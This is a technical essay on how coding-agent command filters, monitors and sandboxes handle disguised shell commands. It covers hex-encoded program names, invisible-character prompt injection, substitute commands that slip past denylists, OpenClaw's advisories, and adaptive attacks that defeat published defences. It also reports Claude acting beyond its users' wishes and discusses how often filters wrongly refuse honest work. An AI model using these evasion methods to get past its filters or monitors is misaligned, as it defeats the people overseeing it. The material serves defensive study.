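Developers doing honest work rarely need to encode a program's name, because program names rarely contain characters that are hard to type or see. A developer who wants to run `hello` can type `hello`. Writing the name in hexadecimal starts the same program but takes longer and is harder to read.

An encoded name is therefore evidence in itself. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often such names appear in malicious commands than in honest ones. The filter can use this evidence without decoding the name, so it avoids the risk of decoding it differently from the shell.

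A wrongful refusal does little harm if the agent can write the command another way. The harness reports the refusal to the model, which can spell the name plainly and try again. The ordinary rules then usually allow a legitimate command, but a malicious one now matches the denylist entry that the disguise was meant to avoid. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, an open-source command check for ten coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, gives the model the reason for a refusal and a way to fix the command.

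The case for refusal is even stronger when a command contains invisible characters, because they often break the command anyway. Lorrain's Bash command failed because of seven zero-width spaces from a web page. A filter that refused the line and listed the characters would have made the problem clearer than Bash's error message did.

The open-source tool Tirith checks commands and pasted text before a terminal runs them. According to a comment in the source code of version 0.3.0, zero-width characters in otherwise pure ASCII text "have no legitimate use". Tirith rates them Critical, its highest severity.

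### Refusing instead of asking

A filter could pass disguised commands to a person for approval. But Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's first count. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though, according to Anthropic. People probably think harder about the direction of a project than about one more shell command. They would also have to decode an encoded command before they could judge it.

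Often nobody sees a prompt to approve a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. *GuardFall*, Adversa AI's survey of open-source agents, found that one agent in unattended mode still blocked commands in its never-run tier but ran most of those meant for approval.

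Warnings have a similar weakness, because in an unattended run only the agent receives them. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reviews an agent's actions and the skill packages the agent installs. In one of the paper's comparisons, reported by Vaughan in an article also titled *ClawSentry*, attacks succeeded in 8.47% of cases when the monitor blocked packages that failed its review, and in 24.56% when it only warned about them. The packages weren't necessarily disguised, but the result suggests that an agent often carries on despite a warning.

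Auto mode in Claude Code now has hard denials too. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add further hard denials.

These denials depend on what an action would do, so if an agent writes a script that assembles a shell command, Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate the assembled command. This check can allow an encoded greeting, which a rule against all encoding would refuse. But it works only if the classifier interprets the command correctly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of which used obfuscation.

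### Honest text that looks disguised

Ordinary work contains many of the characters and notations that attackers use. Some have a plain substitute and some don't.

| Honest use | What a filter might flag | Plain substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Green text in a terminal | `\033[32m` before "hello" | Text without colour |
| A line break in printed text | `\n` between "hello" and "hi" | Two separate commands |
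| A small file sent as text | `aGk=`, which decodes to "hi" | The text itself, though an image has none |
| An emoji made of several others | U+200D between the parts | A simpler emoji |
| A Persian or Indic word | U+200C or U+200D inside the word | None with the correct spelling |
| The flag of Wales | Six tag characters | None |

A rule against every backslash code would be useless in practice because it would stop a large share of ordinary `printf` commands. A rule against real control characters is more practical. It would allow the colour code in the table, because that is visible text until `printf` decodes it. Tirith's source code has a rule, rated High, for real escape characters in pasted text. That rule could still flag text that a developer pastes from a log saved with its colours.

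An agent can't restate a command without an invisible character if that character is a necessary part of the content. For example, a Persian-speaking developer may need a non-joiner to spell a word correctly in a commit message, the note that describes a change to the code. If the filter refuses the character, the developer has to misspell the word. In source code, the developer could write the character's numeric code, `\u200c`, which reviewers can see. But if the filter also refuses numeric codes, the developer has no acceptable way to write the character.

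Hidden instructions can also serve honest purposes. Teachers put them in assignments to catch answers copied from a chatbot. Aiersilan and colleagues report that the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, announced hidden watermarks in material for reviewers to detect reviews copied from a chatbot.

A filter that refused all tag characters would block the marked assignments. The teacher might call that a false positive, but the student using the agent might be glad to learn that the file contains invisible instructions. Whether the refusal is wrong depends partly on whom the filter is meant to protect.

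### The same code in different places

The most useful distinction is between a program's name and the data it receives. Each of these lines contains the same eleven characters of code:

| Line | What Bash does |
|---|---|
| `echo $'\x68\x69'` | Prints "hi" |
| `$'\x68\x69'` | Looks for a program named `hi` |
| `# $'\x68\x69'` | Nothing, because the line is a comment |

Only the second line hides which program will run. A rule that refused only hidden program names would still allow the other two lines, along with colour codes, line breaks, base64-encoded files and Persian commit messages.

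Apache Magpie applies such a rule to every command. A program's name may contain only letters, digits and a few marks such as dots, slashes and hyphens, and may begin with `~/`. The guard refuses a name that contains a variable, a substitution or a file-name pattern. The guard's developers don't have to list every possible encoding, because the rule defines what a plain name looks like.

Even this rule stops some legitimate commands. Programmers often store the name of a program in a variable, such as `CC` for the C compiler, so that the same instructions work on different machines. The guard refuses a line that begins with `$CC`, but the agent can usually look up the value and write `gcc` or `clang` instead, so the refusal adds only a retry.

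Magpie's guard is less strict about lines whose quotation marks it can't match. It refuses them only if they name `git` or `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, or contain characters that the shell could expand into one of those names. Most of the guard's rules concern these two programs, so this avoids many pointless refusals, but it would be a poor choice for a filter meant to stop dangerous commands in general.

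The same distinction applies to here-documents, a shell notation that passes several lines of text to a program. If an agent uses one to write a README, an apostrophe in a word like "don't" can look like an unclosed quotation mark. Magpie's guard treats text that mentions `git` or `gh` as data only if it goes to a plain `cat` or `tee` command, which only copies it, and the rest of the line meets several other conditions. If the text goes to any other program, the guard checks it as commands.

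Tirith makes a similar distinction for base64. Version 0.4.1 blocks a command that decodes base64 and passes the result to an interpreter, and also blocks PowerShell's encoded commands. The PowerShell rule can also block honest work, because an administration tool may encode all its PowerShell commands to avoid trouble with quotation marks. The tool's users would need an exception, because they can't easily change how it writes commands.

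Whether a look-alike letter is suspicious also depends on where it appears. Tirith's manual shows it blocking a web address in which a Cyrillic і replaces the Latin i, because the address leads to a different server. In other text, according to its source code, Tirith flags a Cyrillic look-alike only if the same word also contains ASCII letters, so it doesn't flag an English note followed by a Russian greeting.

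### What Tirith blocks and what it only warns about

Tirith gives each finding a severity. In the manual's examples, it blocks commands with High or Critical findings, and for Medium findings it prints a warning but lets the command run. The table combines the character ratings from version 0.3.0's source code with the two command examples from the newer manual.

| Finding | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|
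| Tag characters | Critical | Block |
| Direction controls | Critical | Block |
| Zero-width characters in otherwise ASCII text | Critical | Block |
| Zero-width characters in other text | High | Block |
| A look-alike letter inside a Latin word | High | Block |
| Decoded base64 passed to an interpreter | High | Block |
| Variation selectors | Medium | Warn |
| Unusual kinds of space | Medium | Warn |
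| A download from an ordinary address, run immediately | Medium | Warn |

These ratings reflect more than the possible damage. A downloaded script can do far more harm than a stray zero-width space, but many respectable projects have users install their software by downloading a script and running it at once, so blocking that would constantly interrupt honest work. Variation selectors can carry hidden data as tags can, but Tirith's code rates them lower, with a note that emoji commonly use them.

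Tirith makes an exception for joiners and non-joiners, ignoring one if the letters on both sides belong to the same script and that script is on a list of 17, which includes Arabic, Devanagari and Tamil. This covers the usual Persian and Hindi spellings, but not a joiner between a letter and a space, which a language lesson might use to show the connected form of a single letter.

The exception also omits the zero-width space, which marks line breaks in Thai and Khmer, and it doesn't apply to emoji. This part of the code doesn't treat flags specially either. Unless the earlier scanner has already set these characters aside, the flag of Wales would produce a Critical finding with the hidden text "gbwls". An English sentence with a joined emoji would also be rated Critical, because the test for "otherwise ASCII" text checks only letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.

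Users can change how Tirith responds to a finding. A strict mode prompts them to acknowledge each Medium warning, and they can set a rule to block after, say, five warnings in an hour. A project's own settings file can only make the rules stricter, so an outside contributor can't use it to weaken them.

Whether Tirith can block a command also depends on the shell. It can block reliably in zsh and fish but can only warn in Nushell. In Bash, it blocks if a self-test shows that it can intercept the Enter key, and otherwise only warns by default.

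Most of these refusals can be overridden. A documented prefix makes Tirith skip its check for one command, though an organisation can disable the prefix. Magpie's guard accepts a written override for each of its seven named rules, such as the one against mentioning other people in a comment, but it has no override for computed program names or unreadable quotation marks. The person who launches the agent can turn the whole guard off, but nobody can do so from within a command, so the agent itself can't override those two refusals.

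### Disguise as one part of a score

Wang and colleagues' monitor, ClawSentry, can allow an action, block it or defer it to a person. It calculates a risk score partly from six ratings:

B = w₁₂₃ · max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + w₄ · D₄ + w₅ · D₅

S = B · (1 + λ · D₆ / 3)

D₁ measures the danger of the tool, D₂ the sensitivity of the file or other target, and D₃ the danger of the command. Encoded text that the shell will run as code raises D₃. D₄ reflects recent risky actions in the session, and D₅ reflects how much the setting is trusted. D₆ measures signs of prompt injection, such as zero-width characters in an outside document. The w's and λ are constants that set how much each part counts.

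Because D₆ is part of a multiplier, hidden characters matter more when the action is already risky. If B is zero, S is zero whatever the value of D₆. If D₆ is 3, the score is 1 + λ times as high as it would be without any sign of injection. The same zero-width space can therefore raise the score only a little when an agent reads a public file but a lot when it tries to read a password.

Fixed rules can still block an action regardless of the score, and uncertain cases go to a language model for review. This should cause fewer refusals over harmless emoji than a blanket ban would, but the decisions are harder to predict.

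### How many wrongful refusals to expect

A rule that refuses none of 10,000 honest commands in a test could still wrongly refuse about 3 in every 10,000. This estimate follows from what statisticians call the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/n. If the rule's true false-positive rate is p, the probability of no refusals in 10,000 commands is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.03%.

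Now suppose that agents issue a million commands, ten of them malicious, and that the rule catches 90% of the malicious ones.

| False-positive rate | Wrongful refusals | Correct refusals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | About 4,000 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 0.03% | About 300 | 9 | 3% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

In the middle row, a refusal is strong evidence that a command is malicious, because a malicious command is 3,000 times as likely to be refused as an honest one. But honest commands are 100,000 times as common, so about 33 of every 34 refusals block an honest command. Stefan Axelsson argued around 2000 that when attacks are rare, the usefulness of an intrusion detection system depends above all on its false-alarm rate.

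The 0.03% is an upper limit, and the actual rate could be far lower. Showing that it's below 0.001% would take about 300,000 honest commands with no false alarms. The 90% is also a high estimate, because it's based on the assumption that nearly every malicious command has a disguise the rule can detect.

Refusal can still be a reasonable policy at these odds. If each wrongful refusal delays a developer by a few seconds and each attack could expose a company's passwords, stopping nine attacks is worth 300 retries. But a refusal would be a poor reason to suspend an account or accuse a developer of wrongdoing.

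### What has been measured

None of the available measurements covers a rule against disguised commands on its own. The closest comes from Anthropic, which ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones (the table's first row).

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and a second check, in which the model reasons before deciding, reduced this to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the second check raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

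Small error rates also add up over a long session. If errors were independent, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.4% would give a session with 100 checked calls a 33% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. At a rate of 0.03%, the chance would be 3%. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, have included a refusal since mid-May 2026, but this figure doesn't separate correct refusals from wrongful ones.

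Wang and colleagues measured a higher rate for whole skill packages, with their monitor wrongly blocking 5.7% to 7.5% of the clean ones, depending on the model that reviewed them. According to Vaughan, that was three or four packages out of 53. With so few packages, three errors are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. A package contains many files and instructions, so this rate isn't comparable with one for single commands.

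The monitor interfered less with complete tasks. With clean skills, four combinations of agent and model finished every task without the monitor and 98.7% with it. The monitor interfered more when a skill contained an attack. In a sample of 60 tasks with such skills, the agent completed 31.7% without the monitor and 25% with it, a difference of four tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to overblocking. The useful instructions and the attack were in the same package, so the monitor couldn't refuse one without affecting the other. The tests also ran unattended, so the monitor refused every action it would otherwise have deferred to a person.

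### Who bears the cost

A low average rate of false alarms can hide frequent interruptions for a few people. A rule against zero-width non-joiners might produce no false alarms in 10,000 commands from an English-speaking office and then stop a Persian-speaking developer several times a day. The rule of three applies only to commands like those in the sample. A convincing test would include commands from people writing in many different languages, developers of emoji software and researchers who study hidden text.

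Anthropic says a false positive in auto mode leads to "a single retry", after which Claude usually finds another way. That holds for an isolated mistake, but if the task requires the refused text, each new attempt may fail for the same reason. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person. In an unattended run there is no one to ask, so Claude Code ends the process.

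A check that fails closed can also block honest work for reasons unrelated to disguise. In zsh and fish, Tirith saves each line in a temporary file before checking it, and refuses the command if it can't create the file. A full disk may therefore cause it to refuse every command, including those that would free space. The prefix for skipping the check doesn't help, because Tirith never starts and so never reads it.

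## Why does evasion keep pace with the filters?

Network monitors, web servers and antivirus software faced disguised input before coding agents did. Attackers found input that a check interpreted differently from the program it protected, developers repaired the check, and attackers found another form. Some repairs covered only the latest disguise, while others removed the mismatch that had made a whole group of disguises work.

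### Network monitors

Intrusion detection systems of the 1990s copied network traffic and searched it for signs of known attacks. Computers send data in packets, and can split a packet into fragments for the receiving machine to reassemble. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that a detection system can't reliably work out from the packets alone what the receiving machine will do with them.

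If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, an attacker can add a stray letter to the monitor's copy, so that it contains "hexllo" where the receiver has "hello". If the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts, the monitor's copy is missing part of the word. In both cases, the monitor's search for "hello" fails.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four products with an imitation of a well-known attack on web servers. All four recognised it in ordinary packets, even when each packet carried only one character. None recognised it after the sender broke the packets into fragments, although the target machine could reassemble them. They could run only some of their tests on one of the products, and another was a general monitoring engine, not a finished detection system. Still, they concluded that a skilled attacker could completely elude all four.

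Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separated the faults that careful programming could fix from those it couldn't. A developer can program a monitor to reassemble fragments. But if a sender transmits the same stretch of data twice with different contents, some machines keep the earlier version and some keep the later one. Without information about which machine is receiving the data, a monitor can't determine which version that machine will keep, however complete its analysis. It also can't always determine whether a packet will reach its destination.

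Their solution was a normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that removes ambiguity before the monitor or the receiver interprets the data. When data is sent twice, it replaces the later version with the earlier one, so both get the same text. *Network Intrusion Detection* lists more than 70 such corrections and also describes an ambiguity that normalisation can't remove.

A better parser is meant to make the filter's interpretation of a command (F) match what the shell executes (B), which requires predicting how the shell will behave. A normaliser changes the command before the shell receives it, so that B matches F. This requires no prediction as long as the changed command has only one possible meaning.

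### Web servers that decoded too late

A web server should give visitors access only to files in the site's own folders, so it checks the path in each address. An address can represent any byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so a space becomes `%20` and "hi" can become `%68%69`. The server has to decode the address to find the file, and the check works only if the server runs it on the decoded path.

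Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (October 2000) warned that two versions of IIS, the company's web server, accepted a malformed address that led outside the permitted folders. A stranger could use it to run programs on the server. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000) that IIS failed to block such a path if an attacker encoded it with certain Unicode characters.

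Microsoft's patch made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid. This was an early case of refusing a form of input instead of trying to interpret it. It presumably caused legitimate visitors little trouble, since ordinary browsers have no reason to produce malformed addresses.

A related flaw appeared seven months later. According to CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001), IIS decoded the name of a file, checked it, and then decoded it again. The code `%25` stands for the percent sign, so `%2568i` becomes `%68i` after one decoding and `hi` after another. A check between the two decodings examines `%68i` and misses `hi`. Rejecting malformed addresses doesn't help, because the address is correctly formed at each stage. The server has to either decode only once or check the path after the last decoding.

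Evasion also keeps pace because many people don't install patches. In August 2000, Microsoft released a patch for another problem that also fixed the earlier flaw, which the company didn't yet know about. CERT/CC still reported that attackers had widely exploited the flaw, presumably on servers whose administrators hadn't installed the patch, even though it was available before the attack.

### Encoded scripts

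Antivirus vendors tried to keep up with disguised scripts by decoding them, until attackers scrambled their code in ways the software couldn't decode. According to Microsoft, vendors then wrote rules to detect the disguise itself, and these became the vast majority of their rules for script-based malware.

Those rules work badly against a slight disguise. Microsoft gives the example of a short script that downloads a web page and runs part of it. Many harmless scripts look the same, so a rule against it would cause too many false positives.

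Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) announced that PowerShell, the company's scripting language, could now log every block of code it processed, including code that a script generated while running. In one example, a script decodes scrambled text and runs the result, and the log shows both the original script and the decoded command. In Windows 10, PowerShell also began submitting scripts, including code they had decoded, to the installed antivirus software. This moved the check to after the last decoding step, where IIS had also needed it.

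Attackers still encode their commands. Red Canary's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of the security firm's report on 2025, ranks obfuscation tenth among the techniques it detected, with 400 threats affecting 8.8% of its customers. Base64 was the most common form, usually in PowerShell commands. Red Canary warns that searches for obfuscation are prone to false positives because administrators encode commands too, and it advises against relying on obfuscation alone to detect attacks.

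These figures include only attacks that Red Canary caught, so they are weak evidence of how often the disguise succeeds. Attackers may keep using base64 because it takes almost no effort and many filters still examine a command before anything decodes it. When a better check is added at one point, the older checks remain elsewhere, and attackers can still benefit from evading them even if the interpreter later reveals the code.

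### OpenClaw's repairs in 2026

OpenClaw's public advisories, which report security flaws and their fixes, show the same contest in a current agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concern the part of OpenClaw that decides whether a command may run. The paper attributes this concentration to a single assumption, that software can identify what a command is by examining its text. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) later counted 602 advisories in all.

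The individual repairs are more informative than these totals, which don't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors. A growing number of researchers were examining it, and its process for handling reports had improved. It was also changing quickly, with about one release a day, according to Chen and Lin.

OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), published on 3 March, describes a mismatch between what OpenClaw analysed and what it ran. When a command began with a wrapper, OpenClaw worked out which program the wrapper would start and checked it against the allowlist. But it could then run the original line, which some wrappers interpreted differently. The advisory classifies the flaw as CWE-436, the code for interpretation conflicts.

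The developers changed OpenClaw's design rather than just correcting how it interpreted those wrappers. OpenClaw now makes a plan of the command, checks the plan, and runs a command rebuilt from it. It also blocks wrappers that would change the command's meaning. As with a normaliser, the shell receives the version that the filter has already interpreted. The flaw described a day earlier in GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) also came from keeping two versions of one command, because OpenClaw trimmed spaces for approval but not for execution.

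The same release, 2026.2.23, fixed a fault in how OpenClaw checked the options of a program on its list of safe tools. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78*, OpenClaw recognised a forbidden option only in its exact spelling and accepted some options it didn't know. The advisory attributes the fault partly to the check not failing closed, which would have meant rejecting any option it didn't recognise. A filter that does this doesn't need a complete list of dangerous options.

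The repair described in OSV's *GHSA-3h2q-j2v4-6w5r* (2026), published on 9 March, was more limited. OpenClaw had overlooked some encoded PowerShell commands, so its developers added the missing names for them to the list it recognises. These commands now need approval, as plain ones do. The developers made the change on 7 March and released it the next day. The repair was quick, and it caused little disruption because encoded commands still run once a user approves them. But it only lengthened a list, so an interpreter that accepts encoded code in another way would need another entry.

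GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), published on 2 July, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's approval screen, which could cut off a very long command while OpenClaw kept the full text for execution. GitLab rates the flaw High and lists 2026.5.18 as the first repaired version, but doesn't describe the repair. Any repair must ensure that a user's approval doesn't cover text the user had no chance to read. OpenClaw could show the whole command, or disable approval when it can't.

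OpenClaw had already fixed a similar fault elsewhere. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-26320*, a confirmation window in OpenClaw's Mac application displayed only the first 240 characters of a message but acted on all of it. That fault affected versions up to 2026.2.13, while the approval screen kept the same weakness until 2026.5.18. The developers evidently didn't check the approval screen when they fixed the confirmation window.

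### Failures that need no disguise

Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) reports that Cursor's developers heard of several ways around their editor's denylist and then told the researchers they were retiring it.

Chen and Lin examined a problem that would remain even if a filter decoded every command perfectly. A different command can do the same job as a forbidden one. If someone forbids `echo` to keep an agent from printing "hello", the agent can use `printf` instead. The rule doesn't cover `printf`, so the agent doesn't need to disguise it.

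They collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from projects on GitHub, or about eight rules per list. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode, an open-source agent, and 136 for Codex. The Claude Code lists were a random sample from more than 24,000 projects. To find out which operations each list's authors wanted to prevent, and which commands they had missed, Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve. It works in five steps:

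1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a command's documentation and proposes file operations that the command might perform. It chooses from seven: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or ownership.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposed command in a sandbox on newly created test files.
3. It checks what happened. A command has read a file if a secret marker from the file appears in the output, and has deleted one if the file is gone.
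4. If the test fails, the model receives the error message and tries to correct its proposal, up to five times.
5. ShellSieve compares the results for listed and unlisted commands. If a list blocks one command that performs an operation but leaves out another, the list blocks that operation incompletely.

Among lists that block at least one way of performing an operation, the failure rate is the share that block it incompletely. It ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across the seven operations. Lists from better-known projects did somewhat better for some operations, but no group had a rate below 44.4%. Only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Rates were also high for all three agents.

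The next table shows how many more commands a list would have to include to block each operation completely on the test machine, a standard Debian Linux installation.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
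| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Changing ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The average of 217 that Chen and Lin highlight therefore applies only to reading files. Closing every gap in the operations that a list covers would take 180 more commands on average, and up to 603.

These figures are a lower bound. Every gap that ShellSieve reported had worked in the sandbox, but the model may have missed others, and a developer's machine usually has more programs than a standard installation. The study also left out network access, because testing it would have required simulated servers.

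Decoding reduces the number of entries a filter needs, but someone still has to know which commands to add. If all 217 missing commands had five letters, and each letter could be written plainly or in hexadecimal, every command would have 32 spellings, and a filter that couldn't decode would need 6,944 entries. Perfect decoding would reduce that to 217, one for each command.

The failure rates depend on an assumption about what the lists are for. Chen and Lin infer a team's aim from the commands on its list, so they assume that a team that bans the usual command for deleting files wants to prevent all deletion. Some teams may only want to stop an agent from habitually using a particular command, and a short list can do that well. But an incomplete list doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose a command that isn't on it, which is the threat Chen and Lin study.

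A command that passes the denylist may still need approval. Chen and Lin consider approval weak protection because users approve nearly everything. Their criticism is fair for human approval, but a model that reviews commands might catch many of the substitute commands, and the study didn't test such a model.

Professionally maintained lists can also be incomplete. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list, maintained by Anthropic, of commands that can run arbitrary code. Auto mode sends these commands to the classifier even if the user has a rule allowing them. Chen and Lin found that the list lacked at least one such command and reported the gap to Anthropic.

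### Why authors miss so many commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why commands are missing from the lists. One was that the people who write the lists don't know the commands. For every operation except deletion, commands that few Debian users have installed were clearly more likely to be missing. List writers probably think harder about deletion because its results are so visible.

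Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got around a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. The difference is statistically significant, though small by the usual convention (Cliff's δ = 0.30). It is consistent with another explanation, that authors deliberately leave out commands with several uses, but doesn't show that they do. A command with more abilities has more chances to do something that a list was meant to prevent, even if the list's author never thought about that command.

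Chen and Lin rejected their remaining explanation, that some commands have abilities nobody would expect from their purpose. Of the commands whose short, community-written guide mentions an operation, 40.1% were gaps in at least one list, compared with 5.7% of those whose guide doesn't. They conclude that the missed commands are "documented in plain sight".

This test is weaker than it looks. Most commands whose guide mentions reading files can read them, while most other commands can't, so the first group would supply a higher share of gaps whatever the authors knew. A better test would compare only commands that can perform the operation. Unexpected abilities may therefore matter more than the study suggests.

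### Does the defender always trail?

On a pessimistic view, filters can never catch up, because an attacker needs only one form of attack that the defender did not foresee. The attacker can also prepare in private. Handley and colleagues assumed that attackers could obtain a monitor's source code and practise against it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated 12 published language-model defences against prompt injection and related attacks by adapting its attacks to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time. A command filter's score on a fixed set of disguised commands could be just as misleading.

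The opposing view is that a defender can stop much of the evasion by refusing whole classes of notation, or by allowing only what the filter can interpret. A denylist lets through a command that the developer never thought of, while an allowlist blocks it or prompts the user to approve it. The developer's oversight then inconveniences the user instead of exposing the machine.

Apache Magpie's rule allows only a few kinds of plain characters in a program name, so no amount of rewording will make an encoded name pass. The results of Nasr and colleagues don't transfer directly to this rule, because it doesn't depend on a model that judges text and can make mistakes that an attacker finds by trying many variations. An attacker who knows the rule can still choose another plain name or look for a bug in the guard.

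This approach also suits coding agents better than it suited networks. Handley and colleagues warned that honest traffic contains a fair amount of strange data, so treating every oddity as an attack would cause false alarms. A network monitor can't ask a stranger's computer to resend its data more plainly, but a harness can ask a model to rewrite a command. Ptacek and Newsham noted that an alarm is of limited use if it reports only that something odd happened. A command filter can act on that alone, because it only has to decide whether to let the command through.

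A filter that allows only input it can interpret still fails when it interprets that input wrongly. The flaws OpenClaw repaired in version 2026.2.23 were in its allowlist and affected commands it had classified as harmless. The double-encoded web addresses were also correctly formed. In each case, the check accepted the input because it incorrectly predicted what another program would do with it. But an allowlist gives developers fewer programs to understand, and they can remove any that prove too complicated.

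Versatile programs, especially interpreters, make both allowlists and denylists less effective. Developers want to allow these programs because they are useful, but their range of uses also makes them likely gaps in a denylist. Strict rules tend to loosen as users add exceptions for the tools they need every day.

Automatic refusal can also work against the user. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could forge traffic that looked like an attack to make a monitor cut off legitimate connections. They advised against reacting automatically to anything an outsider can easily fake. That would include invisible characters in a bug report.

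The evidence suggests that filters can keep up with disguised commands, but not by listing every forbidden command. A rule that requires plain program names blocks thousands of coded spellings at once, with little inconvenience to honest developers. No similar rule covers the many ordinary commands that can read or delete a file, because they have nothing in common except what they do.

Defenders can at least search for these gaps as cheaply as attackers can. ShellSieve examined all 1,709 lists in three hours, for $25 in language model fees. A vendor could run the same kind of search whenever it changes its built-in list or an operating system adds new commands. Users could test their own lists too, though adding 180 entries to a list would also block many legitimate uses of those commands.

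## What still protects the machine when a filter is fooled?

If a disguised command gets past a filter, the shell decodes it and runs it with the user's privileges. A sandbox can still limit the damage without interpreting the command's text, because it restricts which files the running command can open and which addresses it can contact.

### Two spellings, one system call

To create a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Suppose an agent is allowed to write only in a project folder but tries to create an empty file named "hi" in the home folder of its user, Ana. The table shows what happens to two spellings of the command on Linux, with a filter that records matches but blocks nothing.

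| Stage | Plain | Encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Command from the agent | `touch ~/hi` | `touch ~/$'\x68\x69'` |
| Filter's search for "hi" | Match | No match |
| Words after Bash expands them | `touch`, `/home/ana/hi` | `touch`, `/home/ana/hi` |
| System call | Open `/home/ana/hi`, creating it if necessary | Open `/home/ana/hi`, creating it if necessary |
| Kernel's reply | "Read-only file system" | "Read-only file system" |

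In both cases the path that reaches the kernel ends in the bytes 68 69. Bash has already removed the backslashes, so the kernel has nothing to decode. Anthropic recommends a similar test for Claude Code's sandbox, in which the user asks Claude to create a file in the home folder and checks that the attempt fails.

In the earlier notation, a filter checks F(c), while a sandbox checks the actions that B(c, s) attempts. If two spellings of a command, c₁ and c₂, give B(c₁, s) = B(c₂, s), the sandbox treats them the same way, even if F(c₁) and F(c₂) differ.

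This still holds if a later program does the decoding, because the sandbox also confines every program that a command starts. It holds for substitute commands too. The denylists that Chen and Lin studied missed many commands that can read a file, but all of those commands must open it through the kernel, so one sandbox rule covers them.

Network limits depend more on text. Claude Code's sandbox sends connections through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested host. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it relies on the name the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host but reach a different one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's check on where a hostname leads as "best-effort", and recommends controls at a lower level if an attacker might manipulate the lookup.

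### Kernel rules, containers and virtual machines

Anthropic compares several ways to isolate Claude Code. They differ mainly in how much of the agent they enclose and whether it shares a kernel with the rest of the machine.

| Form | What it encloses | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Per-command sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shared |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole agent, including its file tools | Shared |
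| Container | The whole agent and its own set of system files | Usually shared |
| Virtual machine | The whole agent and a complete operating system | Separate |

The first two use rules that the kernel enforces on a process. On Macs, both Claude Code and Codex use the built-in Seatbelt framework. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which gives a command a restricted view of the machine. Claude Code's sandbox also puts the command in a separate network environment that traffic can leave only through the proxy. Codex adds seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks selected system calls.

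A virtual machine provides the strongest separation because it has its own kernel, whereas a flaw in a shared kernel could expose everything else on the computer. It takes more work to set up, unless the vendor hosts it. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines managed by Anthropic, and Codex's cloud version runs in containers managed by OpenAI.

The two products' local sandboxes have different defaults:

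| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network | No hosts allowed until someone approves them | Off |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Even after the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could also read nearly everything, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets users make chosen files unreadable.

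### How the vendors divide the work

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe command rules and the sandbox as separate layers. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks a command's text against permission rules before the command runs, while the operating system restricts the running process. The sandbox therefore "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". OpenAI says the sandbox limits what Codex is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask first.

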